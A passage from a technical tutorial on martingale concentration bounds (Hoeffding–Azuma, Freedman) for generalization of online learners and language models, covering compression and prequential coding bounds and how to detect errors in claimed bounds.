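Let $r_t$ be the learner's loss minus the loss of a fixed comparator $g$ in round $t$, and let $\gamma = 4\max(b, 1/\alpha)$. Because the loss is curved, the midpoint's loss is below the average of the two losses by at least $r_t^2/(4\gamma)$. Rearranging gives

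$$r_t \le 2\big(\tilde\ell_t(h_{t-1}) - \tilde\ell_t(g)\big) - \frac{r_t^2}{2\gamma}.$$

The last term is the *second-order correction*. Freedman's inequality adds a penalty proportional to the expected values of $r_t^2$. The proof applies it to $r_t + r_t^2/(2\gamma)$ with $s = 1/(2\gamma)$, and the correction then cancels the penalty. With probability at least $1-\delta$, what remains is

$$R(\bar h) - R(g) \le \frac{2\,\widetilde{\text{Regret}}_n + 2\gamma\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

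where the regret is now measured on the shifted losses. The excess risk may be negative, and the proof needs no relation between it and the variance.

For squared loss and predictions between 0 and 1, $\alpha = 1/2$ and $\gamma = 8$. With 1,000 models, exponential weights has a shifted regret of at most $2\ln 1{,}000 \approx 13.8$. After 10,000 rounds the bound is 0.0076, compared with 0.0285 from the two-event bound with the same regret. The trainer has to use the shifted losses from the start, because a finished run of ordinary exponential weights does not have this guarantee.

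Some logarithms remain. For estimating a distribution over $d$ outcomes, conventional online methods have an error of order $d\ln(n)/n$. van der Hoeven and colleagues use the first half of the data to set the starting weights and average the predictions over the second half. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the error is then at most

$$\frac{22d + 28\ln(n)\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The $\ln n$ now multiplies the confidence term instead of $d$. But 22 is larger than $\ln n$ until $n$ reaches about 3.6 billion, so the better rate does not guarantee a smaller bound at ordinary sample sizes.

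### Learning from demonstrations

Researchers studying how to train models to answer questions have recently had to choose between these inequalities. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study questions with many acceptable answers. The learner sees one acceptable answer to each training question and is never told whether its own answer was acceptable. It has $N$ candidate rules for judging answers, one of which is right.

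Their algorithm gives every rule a weight and chooses the answer whose accepting rules have the greatest total weight. After seeing the demonstration, it deletes the rules that reject the demonstrated answer. It then doubles the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the learner's own answer. The total weight never increases, and each mistake doubles the weight of the correct rule, so the learner makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, or nine for 1,000 rules, on any sequence of questions.

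Nine mistakes in 10,000 rounds is an average loss of 0.0009. The Hoeffding–Azuma inequality turns this into a bound of 0.0131 on the risk of the random iterate, and nearly all of it is margin. Freedman's inequality in its linear version with $s = 1/2$ gives 0.0023. Joshi and colleagues accordingly use Freedman's inequality, with the mean as a bound on the variance. Their published bound is

$$\frac{16\ln N + 12\ln(2/\delta)}{n},$$

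or 0.0155 here. It is larger partly because it also covers graded rewards and holds for every rule at once.

When the demonstrator sometimes gives bad answers, the bound gains a term that shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* proves that no method can avoid such a term in general. Suppose there are two possible answers and the demonstrator gives the right one 52% of the time. To come within 0.01 of the demonstrator's success rate, the learner needs on the order of 10,000 examples to work out which answer appears more often. A sharper inequality cannot reduce this number, because a smaller sample doesn't contain enough information to identify the more frequent answer reliably.

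The difficulty disappears if the learner may give two or more answers and only the best one counts, since it can then give both. Proving the faster rate still takes care. The learner sometimes does better than the demonstrator and sometimes worse, so the difference can average zero and still have a large variance. Using the mean to bound the variance therefore fails, and the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality would leave a margin of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The proof instead bounds the expected value of $\exp(\frac13\sum_t g_t)$, where $g_t$ is the learner's expected shortfall in round $t$ given the history. It obtains this from the algorithm's own weight updates, one round at a time, and finishes with Markov's inequality. If the learner gives $k$ answers, its expected shortfall is at most

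$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{3\ln N}{\ln k} + 3\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + 1\right).$$

For 1,000 rules, two answers and 10,000 examples, this is 0.0040. If the learner must do well under all $N$ rules at once, a union bound replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(N/\delta)$. A matching lower bound shows that this increase is unavoidable at high accuracy.

All of these results rely on small regret, which is not always possible. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) extends the mistake bound to infinite classes, but it also gives an example with three answers and three rules, each accepting a different pair of answers. If no rule is guaranteed to be right every time and the learner sees only the demonstrations, its regret against the best rule can be at least $n/9$. The average regret then stays above 0.11 however long the run lasts, and a sharper concentration inequality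 does not reduce it.

### Which inequality to use

| Situation | Method | How the margin shrinks, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss above about 8% of its range, nothing known about the variance | Hoeffding–Azuma | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Average loss well below that | Freedman, with the mean as a bound on the variance | $\sqrt{\hat\ell/n} + 1/n$ |
| Large but steady losses | Freedman, with an estimate of the variance | $\sqrt{\text{variance}/n} + 1/n$ |
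| Excess risk with a strongly convex or exp-concave loss, iterates inside a convex class | Freedman on the loss difference | $1/n$ if the regret is logarithmic |
| Excess risk with an exp-concave loss and an improper learner | Training on shifted losses, then Freedman | $1/n$ if the shifted regret is logarithmic |
| Gains and losses against the comparator that can cancel | Hoeffding–Azuma, or an exponential bound specific to the algorithm | $1/\sqrt{n}$, or $1/n$ if such a bound exists |

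The methods for the average risk work even when the data depend on earlier models, but the two Freedman methods for excess risk require independent examples from one distribution.

The 8% threshold applies to 10,000 rounds and 95% confidence. A trainer who can't predict whether the loss will fall above or below it can compute both bounds, each with half the failure probability, and use the lower one. Halving the failure probability raises the Hoeffding–Azuma margin from 0.0122 to 0.0136. For a classifier with an average loss of 0.01, it raises the Freedman bound from 0.0147 to 0.0150.

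## Computing bounds for language model training

A language model processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its log loss is measured in *nats*, each about 1.44 bits. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats per token, while a trained model typically has a loss of 2 or 3.

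Martingales appear in two kinds of bounds for language models. The first uses a martingale over the steps of a training run to bound the average risk of the run's iterates, or checkpoints. The second applies to one finished model and uses a martingale over the tokens of the training text. Only the second needs a union bound over every model that training could have produced. Its published margins range from a fraction of a nat to several nats, while the margin of the first is about 0.01 nats in a large run.

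### Prediction smoothing

Both kinds need a loss with an upper limit, but the log loss can be arbitrarily large. *Prediction smoothing* solves this by mixing the model's probabilities with a small share $\alpha$ of uniform guessing over the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$\tilde p = (1-\alpha)\,p + \frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

Every token now has a probability of at least $\alpha/V$, so the loss never exceeds $\ln(V/\alpha)$. However, the loss on any token can rise by up to $-\ln(1-\alpha)$. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and $\alpha = 0.0001$, the limit is 20 nats and the increase is at most 0.0001 nats per token. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit falls to 13.1 nats, but the increase can reach 0.105 nats. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses the same formula with a fixed $\alpha$ and measures the loss in bits.

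The resulting bound applies to the smoothed model. The original model's risk could still be much higher if that model sometimes assigns almost no probability to the token that actually occurs.

### Online losses from a single pass

The losses in an ordinary training log are online losses if the run never repeats its data. According to *The Coverage Principle* (2025), not repeating data is typical of compute-optimal training, which divides a computing budget between model size and data to minimise the loss.

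Let each document be one example, and let its loss be the mean smoothed log loss of its tokens, which lies between 0 and 20 nats. The tokens of a document depend on one another, but we can assume that the documents are independent draws from one source. If the run uses 10 million documents once each, the margin at $\delta = 0.05$ is

$$20\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 10^7}} \approx 0.008 \text{ nats}.$$

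Early checkpoints perform poorly, so a window over the last million documents is more useful. The margin for this window is 0.024 nats, provided the trainer chose the window before seeing the losses. If the average document loss in the window is 2.80, then with 95% confidence the average risk of its checkpoints is at most about 2.824.

This guarantee applies to the average checkpoint in the window, on new documents from the same source. It covers the final model only if the trainer stops updating it for the whole window. When the loss is falling steadily, the final model is probably better than the average, but this does not follow from the inequality.

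The trainer has to log the loss of each document separately, because the usual training curve averages over tokens. Suppose one document has 100 tokens with a mean loss of 4 nats and another has 900 tokens with a mean loss of 2 nats. The average over documents is 3 nats, but the average over tokens is 2.2. Many programs also join documents and cut the result into sequences of equal length. These sequences are not independent examples, because one document can span several of them.

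Researchers already use late windows informally. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) compares runs by their training loss over the last steps, and *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports averages over the last 10 billion tokens. If documents average 1,000 tokens, that window contains 10 million documents and has a margin of 0.008 nats.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) found that smoothed training loss matched validation loss to roughly the sampling error of the validation loss, which had a standard deviation of 0.001 to 0.002. In *Predictable Scale* (2025), the two losses were lowest at the same learning rate and batch size, although their minimums were 2.279 and 2.038. This result supports using training loss to rank settings, but not to estimate validation loss. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023)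 calls training loss a bad metric when data is repeated, because the models overfit.

### Why one pass is said not to overfit

Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, notes that in single-pass training each new batch is independent of the current weights, so its average loss is an unbiased estimate of the risk. Each gradient step therefore reduces the risk on average if the steps are small enough. A Bayesian average over models minimises the same expected loss, so Aitchison sees no reason to expect Bayesian methods to reduce overfitting in this setting.

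The conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. Unbiased gradients do not limit how far the final model's loss on its training data can fall below its risk. The earlier learner memorised coin-flip labels in one pass. Although it did not use gradient descent, it shows that a single pass alone does not prevent memorisation. Aitchison claims more carefully that single-pass training should not make overfitting worse.

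### A union bound over all finished models

The second kind of bound uses the finished model's loss on its own training text. If a model $h$ is fixed before the text is drawn, the difference between its expected and actual loss on token $k$ has mean zero given the history $x_{<k}$, the text before that token. This holds however strongly the tokens depend on one another.

A finished model depends on all the tokens, so bounding its loss requires the weighted union bound described earlier. A model that compresses to $L$ bits gets a weight of about $2^{-L}$.

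Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, combine these weights with the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality. With $D$ tokens and losses in a range of width $\Delta$, every model satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac1D\sum_{k=1}^D \mathbb{E}[\ell(h,X_k)\mid x_{<k}] \le \frac1D\sum_{k=1}^D \ell(h,x_k) + \Delta\,\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + 2\ln L + \ln(1/\delta)}{2D}}.$$

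The $2\ln L$ term accounts for stating the length of the description. Because the range may differ between tokens, Lotfi and colleagues can choose $\alpha$ separately for each one. A small extra output of the network sets $\alpha$ from the preceding text, and they train that output to minimise the bound.

Earlier bounds counted documents instead of tokens, which left so few examples that the models had to be compressed until they wrote ungrammatical text. Counting tokens allows much larger descriptions. A model with 7 billion parameters at 2 bits each takes up 14 billion bits. With 1.2 trillion tokens and a range of 15 bits, the margin is 0.95 bits per token. For a model with 70 billion parameters, it is 3.0 bits.

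The table shows published bounds for models that Lotfi and colleagues compressed only after training by rounding their parameters to a few levels. The GPT-2 models use 9 billion tokens of web text, and the LLaMA2 models use the 1.2 trillion tokens of the Amber data set.

| Model | Bound on loss, bits per token | Bound on error rate for the top prediction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 7.61 | 74.8% |
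| GPT-2, 355 million | 8.50 | 79.2% |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 10.47 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 58.3% |

All six bounds are non-vacuous because they are below the loss of uniform guessing, which is 15.62 bits with GPT-2's vocabulary and 14.97 bits with LLaMA2's. Larger models predict text better, but within each family their bounds are worse because the compressed size rises faster than the training loss falls.

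To see whether simple word statistics could explain such a result, Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds for Markov chains, which predict from only the last few tokens. The best chain had a bound of 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 for GPT-2 with its full context.

### Only the next token is new

The left-hand side of this bound keeps every training context fixed and resamples only the next token, so it doesn't measure how well the model predicts text that follows contexts outside the training data.

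For example, in a telephone directory, only one digit can follow a given name and the first digits of its number, so a fresh draw gives the same digit. A model that has memorised the directory therefore has almost no loss by this measure, but it can't predict the number of anyone who isn't listed. The union bound limits such memorisation because each random digit adds about 3.3 bits to the model's compressed size. But memorising a million numbers would still have almost no effect on a bound that uses a trillion tokens.

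Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often uncertain, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model can't do well on fresh tokens just by repeating the training text. They estimated the quantity they bound for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found correlations of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks and 99.1% with perplexity, another measure of prediction error. This is fairly weak evidence, because larger models do better on all three measures. Fixed contexts are a more natural assumption in antibody design, where biologists start from known sequences and change a few amino acids.

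Treating whole documents or prompts as examples, as the single-pass bound does, avoids the limit. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) does this for finished models trained on problems whose answers a program can check. The prompts are independent, so the proof needs no martingale, but it needs a union bound over models. The model's answers are random, so the proof treats each one as a fixed function of the prompt, the model and outside noise. The noise has the same distribution for every model, so the union bound still works.

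Only the change from the base model has to be described, because the base model existed before anyone drew the prompts. Zhu and colleagues first train a strong teacher without restrictions, then train a student to imitate it by adjusting a very small set of parameters, which they round to five levels. For mathematics, they had 456,285 prompts and sampled 64 answers per prompt. At these sample sizes, a change that compresses to 5,000 bits would lower the guaranteed accuracy by about 7 percentage points, and estimating the accuracy on a sample of 4,096 prompts would lower it by another 2.

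In each of four subject areas, the guaranteed accuracy for a model with 4 billion parameters was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy but above the base model's accuracy. A single pass over the same mathematics prompts would give the average checkpoint a margin of only 0.2 points, because that bound requires no description of the model.

### Replacing the range with observed variation

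The Hoeffding–Azuma margin grows with the square root of the number of bits per token. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) improves on this with a version of Freedman's inequality that uses only recorded quantities.

Freedman's inequality requires the variance of each loss given the history, which is unknown. Finzi and colleagues replace the unknown mean loss with a prediction made before the token arrives, which is the expected loss under the model's own probabilities. For example, if a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the predicted loss is $0.9 \times 0.105 + 0.1 \times 2.303 \approx 0.325$ nats. The differences between the predicted and actual losses determine a variation term $\Sigma$, which is at most about twice the root mean square of those differences.

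As in the earlier Freedman bound, a union bound over a finite set $K$ of values lets the data choose the parameter $s$. Define the complexity per token as

$$C = \frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(|K|/\delta)}{D}.$$

The margin is then $\Delta C + \Sigma\sqrt{C}$, whereas Hoeffding–Azuma gives about $\Delta\sqrt{C/2}$. When $C$ is small and the losses are close to their predictions, the new margin is much smaller.

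Finzi and colleagues also optimise the smoothing share $\alpha$, which comes out near $C/(1+C)$. The smoothed and rounded model's risk, again with fixed contexts, exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

$$C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{quantisation gap}.$$

The third term is the cost of smoothing, and the quantisation gap is the loss added by rounding the parameters.

Their worked example has 50,000 possible tokens, 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, the usual ratio for compute-optimal training. This makes $C$ about 1/9. With $\Sigma$ and the quantisation gap both near 0.1, the four terms are about 1.22, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.10, totalling about 1.8 nats. A training loss of 2 nats therefore gives a bound of 3.8 nats, well below the 10.8 nats of uniform guessing. The Hoeffding–Azuma term alone would be 2.6 nats, even with a range of only 11.

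They then evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, a public family with up to 12 billion parameters, using checkpoints at the same ratio and 4 bits per parameter. They left out the 12-billion-parameter model because rounding its parameters degraded it too much. The bound improved with scale because the training losses, variation and quantisation gaps decreased. The two largest terms stayed the same, since $C$ depends only on the ratio and the number of bits. The measured variation levelled off near 0.27 instead of 0.1, which adds about 0.1 nats to the worked example for a model with a billion parameters.

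The same inequality also improves the single-pass bound, where $C$ contains no description of a model. Suppose the trainer predicts each document's loss from the average of earlier documents and is typically off by 0.5 nats. For a window of a million documents and 1,000 values of $s$, the margin is then about 0.003 nats instead of 0.024.

### The area under the loss curve as a code length

*Prequential coding* connects the two kinds of bounds. In this scheme, a sender transmits the training text to a receiver, and both start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first batch using the model's probabilities, which takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token with probability $p$. The receiver decodes the batch, and both update their models on it in the same way. Once they have done this for every batch, the receiver has the whole text and a copy of the trained model.

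The length of the message is the sum of the online log losses, which is the area under the loss curve. The average online loss therefore bounds the average risk of the checkpoints, and the total loss is an upper bound on the number of bits needed to describe the final model. This upper bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

The message is far too long for the second kind of bound to be useful, because it also describes every detail of the text. If the average online loss is 3 nats, $C$ is also about 3, and $C\ln V$ alone is 32 nats, three times the loss of uniform guessing.

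A common remedy is to subtract the cost of encoding the same text with the final model, which leaves the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Suppose a run on 10 billion tokens has an average online loss of 3.0 nats per token, and the final model's loss on those tokens is 2.8 nats per token. The difference over the whole run is 2 billion nats, or 2.9 billion bits. For a model with 500 million parameters, this is 5.8 bits per parameter.

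This number is only an estimate of the model's description length. An upper bound would require subtracting no more than the length of the shortest possible description of the text given the model. The final model's code for the text may be longer than that, because the text can contain patterns the model missed, so subtracting its length can underestimate the model's description length.

For the Pythia models, Finzi and colleagues found that the estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. It was larger than the size after rounding, but the trend suggests that it would fall below that size at around 20 to 30 billion parameters. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same area as a quick measure of how much structure a model can learn from a data set, and recommends a teacher–student measurement when rigour matters.

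### Requential coding

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) turns the teacher–student measurement into a valid code. The code describes the student model, which trains only on text it generates itself, while the teacher trains on real data.

1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches from its own probabilities. The receiver has the same student and the same random seed, so it can produce the same list.
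2. The sender uses the teacher to choose one candidate, by a rule that makes the chosen batch follow the teacher's distribution.
3. The message records only the number of the chosen candidate.
4. Sender and receiver both train the student on that batch.

If the teacher's and student's probabilities match, the sender can choose an early candidate, and the message is only a few bits long. The expected length is close to the *KL divergence* from teacher to student, which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's text with the student's probabilities. At a divergence of 10 bits, the sender needs about 1,000 candidates, and identifying the chosen one takes about 10 bits, plus some overhead. The message does not encode the real text, so unpredictable details in the data do not lengthen it.

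Searching through the candidates takes time exponential in the divergence, so sending a large model this way is impractical. But computing a bound requires only the length of the code, which Qiu and colleagues measure by drawing batches directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences. This takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training.

The actual length depends on chance. Each message's length minus its expected length given the history is a martingale difference, so the variance of the total deviation is the sum of the individual variances. Using Chebyshev's inequality, Qiu and colleagues estimate that in a run with 100 million parameters the total length is within 1% of its expected value with 99% probability. A full guarantee should add the 1% chance of a larger deviation to the bound's failure probability.

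For compute-optimal models, the code took close to 1 bit per parameter, and less for larger ones. The table shows the formula by Finzi and colleagues evaluated at several description lengths, with 50,000 possible tokens, 20 tokens per parameter and $\Sigma = 0.3$. It leaves out the quantisation gap. The prequential rows use the losses from the example above.

| Description of the model | Complexity $C$, nats per token | Margin, nats per token |
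|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | 0.555 | 7.3 |
| 4 bits per parameter | 0.139 | 2.1 |
| 1 bit per parameter | 0.035 | 0.7 |
| Full prequential code | 3.0 | 35 |
| Prequential code minus the final model's code (only an estimate) | 0.2 | 2.9 |

Qiu and colleagues tested models with up to a billion parameters. Their bounds were better than those for a hypothetical lossless 4-bit rounding, and improved with scale. The smallest margin they report for web text is 0.26 nats, for a model with 247 million parameters. That model predicts single characters from a set of 96, and a token usually covers several characters, so the figure isn't comparable with margins per token.

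They also found that larger models needed shorter codes to reach the same loss. By this measure, a model with more parameters can be simpler. Rounding could not show this because the size of a rounded model grows with its parameter count.

The guarantee covers the student, not the teacher or a normally trained model, and it still treats the training contexts as fixed. Testing the finished model on a million held-out documents gives a margin of 0.024 nats for new contexts. Compression bounds are more useful for explaining why a model's loss on its own training data is informative.

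### Prequential regret in image classifiers

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether what they call *prequential regret* predicts overfitting. Prequential regret is the code length of the training labels minus the final network's total log loss on those labels. Unlike ordinary regret, it compares the learner with its own final model.

They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in 10 classes, and 99 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The networks differed in depth, batch size and other settings. For each network, they divided the data into 40 blocks of increasing size, trained on the blocks so far, and scored the next block before adding it. On CIFAR-10, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training performance, whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors. An estimate of the information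 stored in the weights had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08.

Regret per example and the gap in loss are highly correlated partly because both are defined as a loss on unseen images minus the final training loss. For regret per example, the loss on unseen images is the average loss on new blocks, and for the gap in loss, it is the test loss.

The theory behind the measure also has a demanding condition, that the final network must give the training labels at least as high a probability as someone could who knew the images, the trained weights and how training works. This is plausible when the network fits the labels well and many different sets of labels would have led to the same weights, but it fails when the network fits poorly or when the exact labels it memorised can be recovered from its weights. Yang and colleagues can't check the condition directly, but three CIFAR-100 networks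 with training accuracy below 25% had negative regret, which can't be an upper limit on a description length.

Their high-probability bound for deterministic training does not exclude any test result. It assumes a random split into $m$ training and $n$ test examples and spreads its weight equally over all $\binom{m+n}{m}$ splits, so it rules out only outcomes with probability below $(\delta/2)/\binom{m+n}{m}$. The worst outcome, with every test example wrong and every training example right, has probability $1/\binom{m+n}{m}$, which is above this threshold. With two training and two test examples, this probability is 1/6, while the threshold at $\delta = 0.05$ is at most about 0.004. The correlation is therefore the only evidence for prequential regret.

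### Subtracting the test loss instead

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final model's test loss in place of its training loss. For $n$ examples,

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{t=1}^n \ell(h_{t-1}, Z_t) - n\,R(h^*),$$

where $h^*$ is the final model and a separate test set provides an estimate of its risk. They want to measure how much a model learns from fine-tuning that carries over to new data, and so to distinguish teaching a new ability from bringing out one it already had.

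The two subtractions give different results when labels are random. Suppose a network memorises 50,000 random labels from 10 classes but predicts uniformly on new images. Its online loss is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats per example and its final training loss is zero, so its prequential regret is about 166,000 bits. Its test loss is also 2.3 nats, so its excess description length is zero. The regret measures everything the network stored, including information that doesn't help on new data, which the excess description length leaves out.

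The expected excess description length divided by $n$ equals the average risk of the iterates minus the risk of the final model. If this difference is positive, the final model has lower risk than the iterates do on average, which the single-pass bound cannot guarantee. Donoway and colleagues prove that the difference is never negative, assuming that no update raises the risk on average. This assumption rules out a last update that ruins the model, but it can fail when the learning rate is large or training continues for too long.

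## Checking a claimed bound and finding its errors

Every bound in this method rests on one equation,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(h_{t-1}, Z_t)\mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] = R(h_{t-1}),$$

where $R$ is the risk that the bound claims to limit. To check a claim, pick a typical round from the log and ask which distribution its example came from, given everything that had happened before. Many errors break this equation. Others leave it intact but apply the result to the wrong rounds, the wrong model or a loss with no upper limit.

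### Data the model has already seen

The earlier learner that memorises coin-flip labels has an average online loss of about 1/2 in its first pass over the data. In the second pass it finds every input in its table and makes no mistakes, although its risk is still 1/2. Someone who treats two passes over 10,000 examples as 20,000 fresh examples gets an average loss of about 0.25 and a risk bound of 0.259.

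The equation fails in the second pass because the expected loss on the next example is then the training loss, which here is zero. Repeated passes show up in the log as a count of examples larger than the data set, and in the curve as a sudden drop at the start of each new pass. Duplicates within a single pass cause the same error without the drop.

Ending the sum after the first pass repairs the bound. If a schedule fixed in advance mixes repeats with fresh examples, one can leave out the repeats, or keep them and count each at the maximum loss $b$. If 2% of the examples are repeats, keeping them adds at most $0.02b$. Shuffling the data before a single pass does not invalidate the bound, because independent examples in a random order are still independent.

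### Losses logged after the update

If a program updates the hypothesis before logging the loss, it records $\ell(h_t, Z_t)$, where $h_t$ has already been trained on $Z_t$. The memorising learner's logged loss would then be zero from the first round.

The first entry in the log often reveals this. An untrained classifier with 10 classes should have a loss near $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats, so a much lower first value is suspicious. A stronger test is to give every row of the data set a random yes-or-no label and run the training code unchanged. No model can predict a random label it hasn't seen, so the error rate in a correct log of 10,000 rounds falls between 0.486 and 0.514 with 95% probability. A lower rate means the program logs too late or reuses rows.

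The faulty log alone is not enough to recover the correct losses. Whoever trained the model has to either repeat the run with the logging line moved, or load saved models and compute each one's loss on the batch that followed it.

### Choices made after seeing the losses

Suppose a model guesses fair coin flips for 10,000 rounds, and its owner divides the log into 100 windows of 100 rounds and reports the bound for the window with the fewest mistakes. The usual margin for 100 rounds is 0.122, so the reported bound falls below the true error rate of 0.5 whenever some window has 37 or fewer mistakes. This happens in about 45% of runs, although the stated failure rate is 5%. The proof requires the window to be fixed in advance, but the owner chose it by looking at the losses.

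Typical signs that a result was selected after the fact are a window with odd endpoints, a run that stops at a dip in the curve, or a report of only the best of several runs. A union bound over everything the owner could have reported corrects for this selection. For the 100 windows, it raises the margin to 0.195. For 50 hyperparameter settings, each trained for 10,000 rounds, it raises the margin only from 0.0122 to 0.0186. The count of settings must include those the owner tried and abandoned.

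For stopping times, Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, point out that most published bounds are invalid if the data influenced the sample size. PAC-Bayes bounds let the user choose a probability distribution over models after seeing the data, at a cost that depends on its KL divergence from a distribution chosen beforehand. For losses between 0 and 1, a classic bound of this kind limits the gap between risk and training loss to

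$$\frac{\lambda}{8n} + \frac{\text{KL} + \ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda},$$

with $\lambda$ and $n$ fixed in advance. Chugg and colleagues make it valid at every round $t$ by replacing the second $\lambda$ with $\lambda t/n$. With a divergence of 5, $\lambda = 800$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 0.020 at the planned 10,000 rounds, the same as before, and 0.030 for someone who stops after 5,000.

### A guarantee for a different model

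A theorem with an average or minimum over rounds on its left-hand side gives no guarantee for the final model, even if the summary refers to "the trained model". *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* describes high-probability guarantees for the last iterate as a separate and more recent line of work, so citing Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues cannot support a claim about the final model. As described earlier, the claim can be repaired by using a random iterate, freezing the model for a final window, or testing the model on new data.

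A claim about a random iterate must also specify how the iterate is drawn. The predictor in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* draws one round and takes all its answers to a question from that round's model. Suppose the right answer is $x$ or $y$ with equal probability, and half of the models answer $(x, y)$ while the other half answer $(y, x)$. Every model's pair includes the right answer. But a program that drew a new model for each answer would give the same answer twice half the time, and so would miss the right answer a quarter of the time.

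### A guarantee for a different distribution

Many training programs choose their examples, for instance by showing the model more of those that are difficult for it. The online losses then measure risk on the chosen examples. Suppose a filter errs on 1% of easy emails and 40% of hard ones, and 10% of all email is hard. Its risk on all email is 0.049. A sampler that draws easy and hard emails equally often gives an average loss of 0.205, and one that leaves out the hard emails gives 0.01.

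If the program knows its sampling probabilities before each draw, it can reweight the losses. Easy emails get a weight of $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ and hard ones $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, which restores the expected value to 0.049. The weighted loss can now reach 1.8, so the margin for 10,000 rounds grows to 0.022. Reweighting cannot help with emails the sampler never draws. If it never draws hard emails, we have to assume the maximum loss of 1 on them, and the overall bound becomes 0.9 times the bound for easy emails, plus 0.1.

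*Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data* (2025) studies a related case, in which an algorithm repeatedly retrains on a sample that it also modifies. The paper bounds the risk under the original population without using regret.

### Losses with no upper limit

A bound for log loss or squared error needs a justification for the value of $b$. Using the largest recorded loss is an error. Suppose a model's losses are below 1 except in one case in 20,000, when the loss is 40,000. The rare case alone adds 2 to the risk, but there is a 61% chance that it never occurs in 10,000 rounds. Using the largest recorded loss as $b$ would then give an apparent bound of about 1.01 or lower.

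Clipping the losses at a fixed $b$ gives a valid bound on the clipped risk, while prediction smoothing bounds the loss by changing the model. A claim about the original loss needs an assumption about its tail. For non-negative losses, it is enough that the expected squared loss, given the history, never exceeds some known $M$. Since $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$ for $x \ge 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{-s\ell}\mid\mathcal{F}_{t-1}] \le \exp\!\left(-sR + \frac{s^2M}{2}\right).$$

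This takes the place of Hoeffding's lemma, and the rest of the proof gives a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2M\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

A root-mean-square loss of 3 nats gives a margin of 0.073 for 10,000 rounds. The losses don't need to be clipped, because a huge loss in the log only raises the bound. Huge losses that did not occur can still add to the risk, and $M$ limits how much. In the example above, $M$ is about 80,000 and the margin is 6.9, which is large but correct. Chugg and colleagues have a version for stopping times.

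Bounds on excess risk also have to control how far the comparator's losses rise above their mean, and for this there are inequalities for *heavy-tailed* martingales. Most of them cut off each difference at some level, apply a Bernstein or Freedman inequality to what is left, and use an assumption about moments for the rest. The results depend on how heavy the tail is:

- If all moments are finite and the $p$-th root of the $p$-th moment grows no faster than a power of $p$, the leading term still shrinks as $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, as *On Linear Stochastic Approximation* (2020) proves.
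- If only the moment of order $\alpha = 1.5$ is bounded, the approach of *Accelerated stochastic first-order method for convex optimization under heavy-tailed noise* (2025) gives a margin that shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$. It applies Markov's inequality to that moment, so reducing $\delta$ from 5% to 0.1% makes the margin about 14 times as large.
- For fixed data sets, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024), in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, obtain rates from $1/\sqrt{n}$ with two finite moments up to $1/n$ as the number of moments grows.

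Truncation is a step to check in such proofs, because it can give martingale differences a nonzero conditional mean. For example, a difference that equals $-1$ with probability 0.99 and $99$ with probability 0.01 has mean zero, but setting it to zero whenever it exceeds 10 changes the mean to $-0.99$. The proof must then subtract the new conditional mean to recover martingale differences, as *On Linear Stochastic Approximation* does.

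### When each example depends on the last

When data such as weather, prices or sensor readings depend on the recent past, the basic inequality still bounds the risk under the distribution of the next example given the history. Presenting this conditional risk as the risk under the long-run distribution is an error.

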